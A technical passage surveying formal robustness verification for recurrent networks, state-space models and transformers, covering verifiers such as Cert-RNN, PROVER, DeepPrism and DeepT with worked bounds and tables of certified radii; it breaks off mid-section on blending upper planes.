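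Du and colleagues also improved the strip around tanh. The earlier verifier DeepZ sets the strip's slope to the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends of the range. On the range from −4 to 0, that slope is about 0.001, so the strip is almost horizontal and 0.99 high. They instead use the slope of the chord between the end points, about 0.25, which reduces the height to 0.54.

Cert-RNN also gains precision by bounding the product σ(x)·tanh(y) as a whole, which introduces one noise term. A simpler version that bounds σ(x), tanh(y) and their product separately introduces three. On a one-step LSTM with 32 units, the full version certified an average radius of 0.0187, compared with 0.0132 for the simpler version. With seven steps, the radii were 0.0056 and 0.0031, a larger relative gain.

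Ryou and colleagues took a third approach with PROVER, the verifier introduced in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. To find a lower plane, PROVER samples 100 points in the rectangle and solves a small linear program for the plane that lies closest to the surface while staying below it at those points. The plane may still cut through the surface elsewhere, so PROVER computes the largest violation exactly, by checking the corners and the points where the derivatives are zero. It then lowers the plane by that amount, which makes the bound sound regardless of which points were sampled.

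The plane closest to each product does not always give the best final margin, just as the smallest area was not always the best choice for ReLU. PROVER computes five candidates for each plane, one from samples of the whole rectangle and four from samples of the triangles formed by its diagonals. Any weighted average of sound planes is also sound, so PROVER can adjust the weights by gradient descent to raise the margin. In a one-step example from Ryou and colleagues, the single planes give a lower bound of −0.11 on the margin, while the mixed planes give 0.01, which is enough for a certificate.

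DeepPrism, a more recent verifier, chooses its planes by a different criterion. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* that PROVER loses precision by computing the upper and lower planes separately. DeepPrism solves for both in one linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of the gap between the planes at the centre of the rectangle and a measure of their tilt. However, this sum splits into one part for each plane, and no constraint links the two, so solving for them separately would give the same planes. PROVER's own criterion, if computed without sampling, also amounts to minimising the gap at the centre. DeepPrism's improvement on image, speech and sentiment tasks must therefore have another source, most likely the penalty on tilt, the exact objective or its finer division of the rectangle.

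### What the three verifiers certified

Ko and colleagues cut MNIST images into 4, 7 or 14 frames and let every pixel change by up to ε, so the perturbation set is the same for any number of frames. For LSTMs with 32 units, the average certified radius was 0.0202 with 4 frames, 0.0165 with 7 and 0.0099 with 14. The average size of a successful attack rose over the same lengths, from 0.2546 to 0.2635 and 0.3148, so the certified radius probably fell because the bounds became looser. Certifying 1,000 inputs took about four hours with 4 frames and a day with 14, on a server with 16 graphics processors.

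Du and colleagues compared Cert-RNN with POPQORN on 1,000 handwritten digits per network. They let only one frame change at a time and took the smallest radius over all frames. The table shows average radii and running times for networks with 32 units.

| Network | Steps | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius | POPQORN minutes | Cert-RNN minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 2 | 0.0084 | 0.0157 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
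| Simple recurrent | 7 | 0.0027 | 0.0037 | 0.64 | 4.01 |
| Simple recurrent | 14 | 0.0190 | 0.0270 | 1.44 | 13.44 |
| LSTM | 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 46.78 | 2.66 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 551.70 | 29.24 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1,522.77 | 90.99 |

On the longer LSTMs, Cert-RNN is about 17 to 19 times faster, but its radii are only 2 to 4 per cent larger. Du and colleagues conclude that networks with fewer steps are more robust, but their simple recurrent network with 14 steps has a radius seven times that of the one with 7. Both verifiers give the same ordering, so the difference probably comes from the trained networks.

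They also certified text classifiers against perturbations within balls around the word embeddings. For an LSTM that classifies film reviews of about 22 words, the average certified radius was 0.0080 and the running time was 41 hours. POPQORN needed more than 24 hours for a single word.

A word's certified radius depends so much on its position that it is a poor guide to which words matter, though both groups suggest that the classifier relies on words with small radii. In one toxic comment, which begins "this is a stupid idea", "stupid" has the smallest radius, 0.0178, but "this" has 0.0183. The radius is 0.0334 for "junk", near the end of the comment, and 0.0564 for the last word, "page".

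When every frame may change, the radii shrink from 0.0157 to 0.0126 for the two-step network and from 0.0270 to 0.0127 for the 14-step network. (Ko and colleagues tested this case first, although Du and colleagues say that POPQORN cannot handle it.) *RNN-Guard* (2023) focuses on such perturbations. It replaces zonotopes with a more precise kind of set that has the same time complexity, and its certified accuracy is up to 2.18 times as high.

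PROVER was more precise and faster than POPQORN on a seven-frame LSTM. For changes to the first frame, it took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 with mixed planes, compared with 2,160 for POPQORN. Ryou and colleagues then varied the size of the network. The table gives the share of 100 correctly classified MNIST images that PROVER certified when every pixel could change by 0.01.

| Frames | LSTM layers | Units per layer | Single planes | Mixed planes |
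|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 89% | 91% |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 92% | 93% |
| 4 | 1 | 128 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 65% | 95% |
| 7 | 1 | 32 | 56% | 63% |

Adding three frames lowered certification by 28 percentage points even with mixed planes, but quadrupling the width did not lower it. Adding layers lowered it only with single planes. Ryou and colleagues suggest that a deeper network gives the optimiser more planes to adjust.

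General-purpose linear bounds have since outperformed PROVER, even without branching, on the seven-frame network and on two LSTMs that Shi and colleagues trained to read CIFAR-10 images in four frames. They selected 100 difficult images for each LSTM. For the 32-unit LSTM, PROVER certified 8 images and the general-purpose bounds certified 16. For the 64-unit LSTM, the counts were 3 and 9.

Ryou and colleagues were also the first to certify speech classifiers. PROVER also uses lines to bound the squares and logarithms in the preprocessing stage before the LSTM. For spoken digits, with about 15 frames per recording and two LSTM layers of 32 units, single planes certified 86 per cent of the recordings for perturbations of −90 decibels and 70 per cent at −80. Bounding the preprocessing with intervals instead lowered these figures to 61 and 20 per cent. For a classifier with 35 words, mixed planes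 certified 75 per cent at −110 decibels and 46 per cent at −100.

These perturbations are very quiet. At −80 decibels, the largest change is one ten-thousandth of the signal's peak. The smallest step in a full-volume 16-bit recording is about −90 decibels, so the certificates for the 35-word classifier cover changes smaller than a rounding error.

### Splitting the neurons that matter most

Besides using better planes, a verifier can split neurons after the bounds fail. In a recurrent network, the time step of the split neuron matters. In the two-step example, splitting p₂ does not tighten its bound, because p₂ equals its input when it is on, and the bound on that input is still 3. Splitting both p₁ and q₁ gives four cases, each with p₁ + q₁ at most 2. The bound on p₂ then falls to 2, which is exact.

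The 2026 method of Lin and Hong is built around this effect. It works as follows.

1. Compute bounds with POPQORN's method, and stop if they prove robustness.
2. Otherwise, list the hidden neurons whose input ranges include zero, at every step.
3. Rank them with a gradient-based version of SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each neuron contributes to a score, here the score of the correct class. Keep the top five.
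4. Take the earliest of these and split its range at zero.
5. Recompute the bounds for all later steps in both cases. If either case fails, split the next neuron on the list.

Lin and Hong set a limit of five successive splits, or at most 31 splitting operations. In LSTMs, they choose where to split each gate using the same kind of area rule as GenBaB.

They tested the method on the first 50 samples of each dataset, with a ball of the same ℓ₂ radius ε around every frame. For each sample, they raised ε from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until the plain bounds failed, up to a maximum of 0.1. They then tried splitting at the ε where the bounds failed and counted the sample as recovered if splitting succeeded. A recovered sample may therefore have gained as little as 0.001 in certified radius.

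The table shows how many of the plain bounds' failures the method recovered for simple recurrent networks with 16 or 64 hidden units. The plain bounds failed on all 50 samples unless the table gives another total.

| Data | Steps | ReLU, 16 units | tanh, 16 units | ReLU, 64 units | tanh, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 24 of 43 | 35 | 32 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 16 of 47 | 34 | 26 | 15 |
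| CIFAR-10 | 24 | 16 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| Pen strokes | 35 | 15 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 40 | 13 | 22 | 7 | 2 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 5 | 16 | 3 | 6 |

With 128 units and 45 pen-stroke steps, the method recovered 6 of 50 failures for ReLU and 1 of 50 for tanh. Across all four widths, ReLU recoveries on pen strokes fell from 58 of 200 at 30 steps to 25 of 200 at 45. Lin and Hong attribute the drop to five splits removing a smaller share of the error when more steps contribute to it. This explanation fits the two-step example.

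Width has a less regular effect. On eight-step CIFAR-10 sequences, the ReLU networks with 32 and 64 units had more recoveries than those with 16 or 128. A wider network has more unstable neurons, so five splits cover a smaller fraction of them. PROVER's results did not worsen with width. It can adjust its planes at every product, while Lin and Hong's budget stays at five neurons. Their results on width may therefore reflect the fixed budget more than a property of wide networks.

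They also tried small LSTMs on MNIST, with 4 to 32 units.

| Steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Lin and Hong note that the number of recoveries peaks at intermediate widths, around 8 units. For one step, this is partly because the wider networks had fewer failures to recover, and the two widest had the highest share of failures recovered. Recoveries decline more clearly with the number of steps, from 112 of 176 failures at two steps to 42 of 200 at seven.

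With 50 samples per network, small differences between cells mean little. The true recovery rate could plausibly be about 41 to 70 per cent for the "24 of 43" result and about 6 to 24 per cent for "6 of 50". These two results also differ in dataset, length and width, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of any one of these. Lin and Hong acknowledge that the first 50 samples may not be representative and that retraining the networks or redrawing the random samples used for the SHAP scores could change the results.

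The starting bounds are also weaker than current ones. For ReLU, Lin and Hong use parallel lines, as Fast-Lin did, and don't optimise the slopes. Better slopes might have certified some of the recovered inputs without any splitting. Splitting always increased the running time, and more so for tanh, because the verifier has to recompute its lines in every case. Lin and Hong report no attacks on the inputs that stayed uncertified, so some may have real counterexamples that splitting could not remove.

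## Certificates that hold for inputs of any length

A proof about a network unrolled for ten steps covers only sequences of ten steps. A guarantee for every length needs an invariant, which is a set of states that the network never leaves. To establish one, it is enough to check that the set contains the initial state and that, from any state in the set, every permitted input leads to a state in the set. By induction, the network then stays in the set for any sequence of permitted inputs. If the output layer also gives the right answer for every state in the set, the network is right at every length.

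If a single neuron hₜ = ReLU(0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) starts at 0 and receives inputs between −1 and 1, its state stays between 0 and 2 for any number of steps. This interval is an invariant, because a state of at most 2 leads to a state of at most 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2. The hard part is finding a suitable invariant. Verification at unbounded length can be undecidable, so no algorithm finds one for every safe network.

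### Invariants for ReLU networks

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, look for invariants of one simple form and check them with Marabou, a verifier for feedforward networks. Their example is the neuron vₜ = ReLU(vₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with inputs between −3 and 3. They ask whether its output can reach 16 within five steps, and propose the invariant that the value stored before step t is at most 3(t − 1).

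To check the bound on the stored value, the method builds a network with a single copy of the cell that takes the stored value and the time t as ordinary inputs. Marabou first proves that if the stored value is at most 3(t − 1), the next one is at most 3t, so the bound carries over to the next step. It then proves the property itself. For t up to 5, the stored value is at most 12, so the output is at most 15. The method adds one neuron to the network, however many steps the property covers.

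For one neuron, a binary search finds the slope, here 3. The search raises the slope if the bound does not carry over from one time step to the next, and lowers it if the bound holds but is too weak to prove the property. When several neurons feed one another, changing one slope can invalidate the bound on another, so a mixed-integer program sets all the slopes of a layer together.

On a small speaker-recognition network and 180 steps, this took 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues then ran 2,850 robustness queries on six networks of roughly 220 neurons, with 2 to 20 steps and changes of up to 0.01 to every input number. In each query, they checked only whether the second-placed class could overtake the first. They proved robustness in 1,919 queries (67 per cent), and the other 931 were inconclusive.

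These invariants still assume a maximum number of steps, because a bound such as 3(t − 1) grows without limit. The bound has to grow in the example, where six inputs of 3 bring the output to 18. But bounds of this form keep growing even when the state does not. For the neuron with the factor 0.5, the best such bound is t − 1, which allows a value of 179 before step 180, although the constant 2 would be a valid bound. Jacoby and colleagues proved fewer queries at longer horizons, which they attribute to this looseness. They describe a different approach, taken in Zhang, Shinn and colleagues' *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, which computes invariants as polytopes (regions with flat sides).

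### Learning an automaton from the network

If the inputs are strings over a finite alphabet, one can also replace the network with a finite automaton, for which checking all lengths is routine. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) treats the network as a black box that accepts or rejects strings. The specification is an automaton that accepts every string the network is allowed to accept.

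1. A learning algorithm, L*, runs the network on strings of its choice and builds a small automaton that agrees with the answers.
2. A model checker looks for a string of any length that the learned automaton accepts and the specification forbids.
3. If there is one, the network reads it. If the network accepts it too, it is a counterexample. Otherwise L* uses it to correct the automaton, and the procedure returns to step 2.
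4. If there is none, the procedure draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. Any such string goes back to L*. If none turns up, the verdict is "satisfied".

Any counterexample this procedure returns is a real violation of the property. A verdict of "satisfied" means that, with a stated confidence, a random string violates the property with probability below some small ε. Some strings may violate it even when this statement is true, so the verdict is weaker than a claim that the network is robust on every string with the same confidence.

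The guarantee is also weaker for longer strings. The random strings stop after each letter with a fixed probability, so long ones are rare. If the average string has 49 letters, strings of more than 500 letters have a total probability of about 0.00004. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set ε to 0.0005 in their main experiment, so under that distribution a network could be wrong on all strings of more than 500 letters and still pass.

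The method is more convincing as a way to find errors. On 138 specifications for LSTMs that had learned random automata, it found 109 violations in an average of 21 seconds. Random testing found 122 but took an average of 92 seconds, and its counterexamples averaged 111 letters instead of 11. A learned automaton contains loops, and repeating a loop can turn one error into a family of errors. For example, one LSTM wrongly accepted "abce" repeated n times and followed by "e", for every n from 1 to 100. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found such patterns for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

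*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* describes a variant that directly learns an automaton for the forbidden strings that the network accepts. If the learned automaton accepts no strings, the probability of a violation has a proven upper bound. If it accepts any, the network certainly violates the property.

### Intervals that settle

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, prove deterministic guarantees for some state-space models and related recurrent networks. Their input is a document, such as a film review, that follows a context of any length. In Mamba and in minGRU, a recurrent network whose gates do not read the state, each number in the state has its own recurrence:

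hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ, with aₜ at least 0 and less than 1

Both coefficients depend on the latest few inputs to the layer, but not on the state.

Suppose IBP has already produced intervals for aₜ and uₜ. Since aₜ is never negative, aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ never decreases as hₜ₋₁ increases. The maximum and minimum of the new state therefore come from the maximum and minimum of the old state, so if both ends of the old interval can occur, both ends of the new one can too. Given the coefficient intervals, the recurrence adds no looseness to the bounds, however long the input is.

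The coefficient intervals can be very loose, partly because IBP lets aₜ and uₜ vary independently even though they come from the same tokens. In models with ordinary training, IBP reduced the margin by 508 to 178,000 times as much as the network's true sensitivity to small changes implied. But this ratio stayed about the same or fell slightly as the context grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

The interval for one number settles if the coefficient intervals repeat. Let a lie within s of m, let u lie within q of p, and let the state h lie within r of c. Then

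ah + u − (mc + p) = (a − m)c + a(h − c) + (u − p)

and the three terms on the right are at most s|c|, (m + s)r and q in size. The new centre and radius are therefore

c′ = mc + p and r′ = (m + s)r + s|c| + q

If m + s is less than 1, both converge. Setting c′ = c and r′ = r gives their limits:

c* = p/(1 − m) and r* = (s|c*| + q)/(1 − m − s)

With a = ½ and u between 0.9 and 1.1, the centre is 2 and the radius 0.2, so the interval runs from 1.8 to 2.2. (If a is uncertain, this formula is slightly looser than tracking the two ends exactly. For a between 0.4 and 0.6 it gives 1.25 to 2.75, whereas the exact interval is 1.5 to 2.75.)

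When a context repeats a passage of P tokens, the intervals settle in the same way, with the P steps combined into one. Each copy may be perturbed differently. The settled intervals of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the number of passes over the passage does not depend on how many copies there are.

Once the state is between 1.8 and 2.2, it stays there, but it starts at 0. Xie and Alanwar give the example of a classifier that is correct if the final state exceeds 1.45. After an infinite context, the state is at least 1.8, so the classifier is certified. After one context token and one document token, each adding 0.9, the state is 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35 and the classifier is wrong, so a certificate for the infinite context does not cover any finite context.

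Their uniform certificate covers every number of copies, including none, by enclosing the path from 0 as well as the settled interval. In the example, the document then starts from a state between 0 and 2.2 and ends between 0.9 and 2.2. That range is too wide to prove "above 1.45", as it should be, but it would prove "above 0.875". However, the interval stays wide no matter how small the perturbation is. When each number in the embeddings could change by at most 10⁻⁸, the infinite-context certificate succeeded on 84 to 93.5 per cent of reviews for ordinarily trained models, and the uniform certificate succeeded on at most 0.5 per cent.

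### Intervals that grow while the network contracts

The argument fails once the recurrence mixes numbers with different signs. Let the state be a pair of numbers with

hₜ = Whₜ₋₁ + (½, ½)xₜ, where W = 0.6·[[1, 1], [−1, 1]]

and let xₜ lie between −ε and ε. The matrix rotates every vector by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.6√2, about 0.85. The state's length therefore never exceeds about 4.7ε.

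Intervals describe a pair of numbers by an upright box. Rotating a square box by 45 degrees produces a diamond, and the upright box around the diamond is larger than the original. In numbers, IBP replaces the entries of W by their absolute values, so a radius of r in both coordinates becomes 0.6r + 0.6r = 1.2r, and the new input adds ε/2:

rₜ = 1.2rₜ₋₁ + ε/2

Adding 2.5ε to both sides gives rₜ + 2.5ε = 1.2(rₜ₋₁ + 2.5ε). Since r₀ = 0,

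rₜ = 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1)

After 50 steps the radius is about 22,700ε. This is the wrapping effect, an old problem in interval arithmetic.

Disks avoid the looseness that rotation adds to boxes, because a rotated disk is still a disk. Xie and Alanwar prove that if the rotation does not depend on the input, the disk's radius is at most π/2 times that of the smallest disk with the same centre that contains all the reachable states. No such constant bound holds for disks if the rotation depends on the input. In their tests on two trained state-space models that rotate their state, the looseness ratio for boxes was about 10⁶⁵ even without any context, while the ratio for disks stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length. A zonotope can also follow a rotation exactly, but it gains a noise term with every new input, so on a long sequence the verifier has to merge terms and loses precision.

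LSTMs can have the same problem. Xie and Alanwar construct one with two hidden units, using W as the recurrent matrix. They fix the input and output gates at about 0.9997 and the forget gate at about 0.0003, so that the cell is close to

hₜ = tanh(tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + (½, ½)xₜ))

Since tanh never increases the distance between two values, this network contracts too, and its true states stay within a distance proportional to ε. The interval radius again grows by about 20 per cent per step while it is small, and stops growing only when tanh flattens out, at a radius of about 0.47. In the limit, each hidden number's interval is at least 0.94 wide for every ε above zero, although hidden numbers only range from −1 to 1. In a simulation with ε = 10⁻⁸, the interval was 0.943 wide after 400 steps, but the hidden numbers varied by only 4 × 10⁻⁸ across 2,000 random input sequences. The problem does not affect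 short sequences, because the interval needs 90 steps to reach half its final width.

After one token changed, the typical radius that interval bounds could certify for trained LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler gated cell) fell to about a ten-thousandth of its starting value or less within 16 steps. From 128 steps on, interval bounds certified nothing. Linear bound propagation with CROWN still certified at least a tenth of the starting radius after 64 steps on every document tested, but each bound took almost three minutes to compute. On Mamba, the radius certified by interval bounds grew with distance from the changed token, because a distant token has less effect. It is an open question whether any description of fixed size can certify gated cells for inputs of every length.

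### Training for unbounded contexts

Ordinary IBP training does not produce models with good certificates for long contexts. In Mamba and minGRU, a state value that decays slowly also responds slowly to new input. Suppose each step multiplies the state by a = 0.9999 and adds 0.0001 times a quantity that may vary by 1 in either direction. The interval's radius is only 0.05 after 512 tokens, but it approaches 1 as the context grows without limit. Training on short documents can therefore reduce the robust loss by making the state update more slowly, without shrinking the infinite-context interval.

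Xie and Alanwar first trained small two-layer models with standard IBP on film reviews of at most 512 tokens. Each word could change to any of up to eight synonyms. The table gives the percentage of reviews certified, averaged over three training runs. The third model, of the S4D type, has a fixed value of *a* and takes in new input at a rate that does not depend on that input.

| Model | No context | Infinitely many copies | Every number of copies |
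|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 47.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| minGRU | 52.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| S4D type | 42.5 | 39.8 | 33.2 |

The S4D-type model kept most of its certificates, as expected from the explanation. However, all these models classified only 62 to 68 per cent of unaltered reviews correctly.

A second study included the uniform certificate in the training loss from the start and limited each number's memory to about 512 tokens. This worked for minGRU, which reached 83.7 per cent accuracy. The uniform certificate covered 72.2 per cent of reviews, 2.8 points fewer than without context. The result did not depend on the memory limit.

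Mamba did worse under the same training, which kept 99 per cent of its certificates for every number of copies but lowered accuracy by an average of 9.9 points. Two of the three runs ended below the 78 per cent minimum accuracy that Xie and Alanwar had set in advance. With only three runs, the average loss is very uncertain, and its 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 28.6 points to a gain of 8.8. The first study's training schedule also contributed to its failure, since a gentler schedule preserved 78.5 per cent of Mamba's infinite-context certificates without any new loss term. Training on the settled interval instead of the uniform certificate kept at least 80 per cent of them and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

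Some of this robustness comes from the models forgetting earlier input. After 4,096 neutral tokens, the models with limited memory retained no detectable trace of the review. On a separate task that required memory, only a memory limit of 2,048 tokens, twice the span the task needed, preserved both the uniform certificates and most of the memory.

The certificates also cover few of the contexts that an attacker could write. Each one covers a particular passage repeated any number of times, with permitted changes. Another version covers every sequence of tokens from a fixed set by putting one box around the embeddings of all the tokens in the set. With a single neutral token in the set, it certified 85.5 per cent of 200 reviews for Mamba and 75.7 per cent for minGRU, but with 8 or 64 tokens it certified none. Neither version covers attacks that insert or delete words in the review.

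Finally, the proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. Xie and Alanwar rechecked most of their certificates with outward rounding, which guards against rounding errors in the verifier but not in the deployed network. Those errors can matter a lot over unbounded contexts. For example, a = 1 − 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the influence of earlier inputs never fades, whereas in exact arithmetic it would fade slowly.

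## Bounding the products inside self-attention

An LSTM's gates multiply its memory values, so LSTM verifiers need planes to bound these products. Transformers contain far more products of this kind. Each attention score is a sum of products qk, where q is an entry of a query and k is an entry of a key. Each output is a sum of products of attention weights and values. For a sentence of 32 words, with keys and values of length 64, one head computes 32 · 32 · 64 = 65,536 products for the scores and the same number for the outputs.

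ReLU methods rely on fixed weights, so they cannot handle these products. Backward substitution replaces z with Wx + b and multiplies known coefficients, but in qk the coefficient of q is k, which also varies with the input. Splitting at zero does not help either, because qk remains nonlinear whatever the signs of q and k.

### Two planes above and two below

Suppose earlier bounds put q between q⁻ and q⁺, and k between k⁻ and k⁺. Then q − q⁻ and k⁺ − k are never negative, so their product isn't either. Expanding (q − q⁻)(k⁺ − k) ≥ 0 gives

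qk ≤ k⁺q + q⁻k − q⁻k⁺

Since q⁻ and k⁺ are known numbers, the right-hand side is a plane. The other pairings give a second upper plane and two lower ones. The last column of the table shows them for q between 0 and 2 and k between −1 and 1.

| Never negative | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (q − q⁻)(k⁺ − k) | qk ≤ k⁺q + q⁻k − q⁻k⁺ | qk ≤ q |
| (q⁺ − q)(k − k⁻) | qk ≤ k⁻q + q⁺k − q⁺k⁻ | qk ≤ −q + 2k + 2 |
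| (q − q⁻)(k − k⁻) | qk ≥ k⁻q + q⁻k − q⁻k⁻ | qk ≥ −q |
| (q⁺ − q)(k⁺ − k) | qk ≥ k⁺q + q⁺k − q⁺k⁺ | qk ≥ q + 2k − 2 |

Neither upper plane is better everywhere:

| Point (q, k) | True product | q | −q + 2k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| (2, −1) | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0), the centre | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At (2, −1), the plane q is too high by 4 and the plane −q + 2k + 2 is exact. At (0, 1), q is exact and −q + 2k + 2 is too high by 4. Averaged over the box, each plane is too high by 1. Taking the smaller of the two at every point would cut the average error to ⅓ and the largest error from 4 to 1. But the resulting bound consists of two planes joined along a line, and Liu and colleagues point out that carrying such bounds through a transformer would make the number of planes grow exponentially.

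### The first verifier for transformers

In 2020, Shi and colleagues bounded the product qk with one plane below and one above, each chosen to minimize the average error over the box. The surface qk is a saddle, and subtracting a plane from it leaves a saddle, which has no lowest point inside the box. A plane is therefore valid on the whole box if it is valid at the four corners. This gave them a formula for the best plane, whereas POPQORN runs a gradient search for every product.

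They also proved that the two upper planes are equally good, as are the two lower ones. They always used the pair that is exact along the edge q = q⁻, which in the example gives −q ≤ qk ≤ q.

A fixed choice of plane can fail to exploit a known relationship between q and k. Suppose both depend on one input x between −1 and 1, with q = 1 + x and k = x. Their product is x + x², which never falls below −¼. The lower plane −q becomes −1 − x, whose minimum is −2, the same bound that interval arithmetic gives.

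The planes also have to fit into bound propagation. Full backward substitution through attention requires coefficients for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues avoided this by working forwards through attention and backwards elsewhere:

1. Bound every query, key and value entry by linear functions of the perturbed embeddings alone.
2. Insert these functions into the planes for each product and add them up, which gives linear bounds on the scores.
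3. Continue forwards through softmax, whose division becomes a product with a reciprocal, and through the weighted sum of values.
4. For neurons in later layers, substitute backwards only as far as the nearest attention layer, then insert the linear bounds stored there.

If only a few words are perturbed, this reduces the number of coefficient matrices by a factor proportional to the sentence length. Working forwards everywhere would be even faster but give looser bounds, because fewer terms cancel. Shi and colleagues compared all three procedures on transformers with hidden layers a quarter of their usual size. The table shows the average certified ℓ₂ radius for a change to one word, and the computation time.

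| Procedure | Yelp radius | Yelp seconds | SST radius | SST seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward everywhere | 0.599 | 12.4 | 0.366 | 12.6 |
| Backward everywhere | 0.947 | 140.4 | 0.439 | 178.8 |
| Forward through attention only | 0.946 | 26.0 | 0.439 | 24.3 |

The classifiers decide whether a text is positive or negative, using restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The combined procedure was almost as precise as working backwards throughout, and five to seven times faster.

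The main experiments used transformers with up to three layers, four attention heads and hidden sizes of 256 and 512. The layer normalisation did not divide by the standard deviation, which made the networks easier to certify. Each average covers ten sentences of at most 32 words. The last column gives the average distance to the nearest word that changes the classification.

| Data | Layers | Interval bounds | Shi and colleagues | Nearest successful word |
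|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

With interval bounds, each extra layer shrinks the certified radius by a factor of several hundred to more than a thousand. Linear bounds shrink it much less, but with three layers the radius is still only 29 per cent of the distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction on SST, and 7 per cent on Yelp. Shi and colleagues left out large pretrained models such as BERT because nobody could bound them tightly.

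The certified radii also indicate fairly well which words matter. SST rates phrases from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). In 100 sentences, the words with the smallest certified radius relative to the length of their embedding were on average 0.57 points from neutral, and those with the largest were 0.01 points from neutral. When words were ranked by gradient instead, the corresponding averages were 0.47 and 0.40. In LSTMs, the certified radius depended heavily on a word's position. Position matters less in the one-layer transformer used here, probably because a change to any word passes through the same number of relaxations.

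### Multiplying zonotopes

Zonotopes can also describe the queries and keys, but ordinary ones fit ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ balls badly. Their noise terms vary independently between −1 and 1, so the zonotope has to enclose the ball in a box. If a neuron adds up all 256 numbers of an embedding, the sum can change by at most 16ε within an ℓ₂ ball of radius ε, but by up to 256ε within the surrounding box.

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, introduced the verifier DeepT, which uses multi-norm zonotopes. These describe each number as

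x = c + a·φ + b·e

The list φ represents the original perturbation and has an ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ norm of at most 1. The entries of e vary independently between −1 and 1, as in an ordinary zonotope, and can represent the errors that relaxations add. For an ℓ₂ perturbation, x stays within ‖a‖₂ + ‖b‖₁ of the centre c.

To multiply two such numbers, write them as q = c₁ + r₁ and k = c₂ + r₂, where r₁ and r₂ contain all the noise. Then

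qk = c₁c₂ + c₁r₂ + c₂r₁ + r₁r₂

Every term except r₁r₂ is constant or linear in the noise, so the verifier can keep it exactly. If |r₁| is at most R₁ and |r₂| at most R₂, then r₁r₂ lies between −R₁R₂ and R₁R₂, and the verifier can replace it with a single new noise term. In the example, q = 1 + e₁ and k = e₂, so the product e₂ + e₁e₂ becomes e₂ + e₃. This bounds qk between the parallel planes k − 1 and k + 1. Each is halfway between the two planes derived above for the same bound, lower or upper.

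If q and k share noise, the verifier can bound their product more tightly. With q = 1 + x and k = x, the leftover term is x², which lies between 0 and 1. The product therefore lies between −1 and 2, whereas the fixed lower plane gave a lower bound of −2.

The replacement generally loses precision, because r₁r₂ is not independent of the other noise terms. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes that multiplication is inexact for ordinary zonotopes but exact for polynomial zonotopes, which keep products of noise terms. However, keeping every product takes a lot of computation. *Matrix Zonotopic Attention* (2026) counts up to h + L + Lh noise terms when a matrix with L terms multiplies a vector with h. With 100 terms on each side, one multiplication can produce 10,200.

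Bonaert and colleagues reported average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art, and certified long sentences in which every word could change to any of its synonyms. However, Huang, Wei and colleagues (*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, 2026) describe DeepT as faster than the backward propagation of Shi and colleagues but no more precise. The two accounts probably refer to different versions of Shi and colleagues' method, since its combined procedure is in principle less precise than full backward substitution, and the difference may grow with depth. In the GenBaB tests on small vision transformers, linear bounds without branching also certified more images than DeepT.

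### Blending the planes

The newer methods return to the planes and let the verifier choose between them. The verifier BuFFeT, which Liu and colleagues introduced in May 2026, starts from the creased roof. If U₁ and U₂ are the two upper planes, the smaller of them is

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

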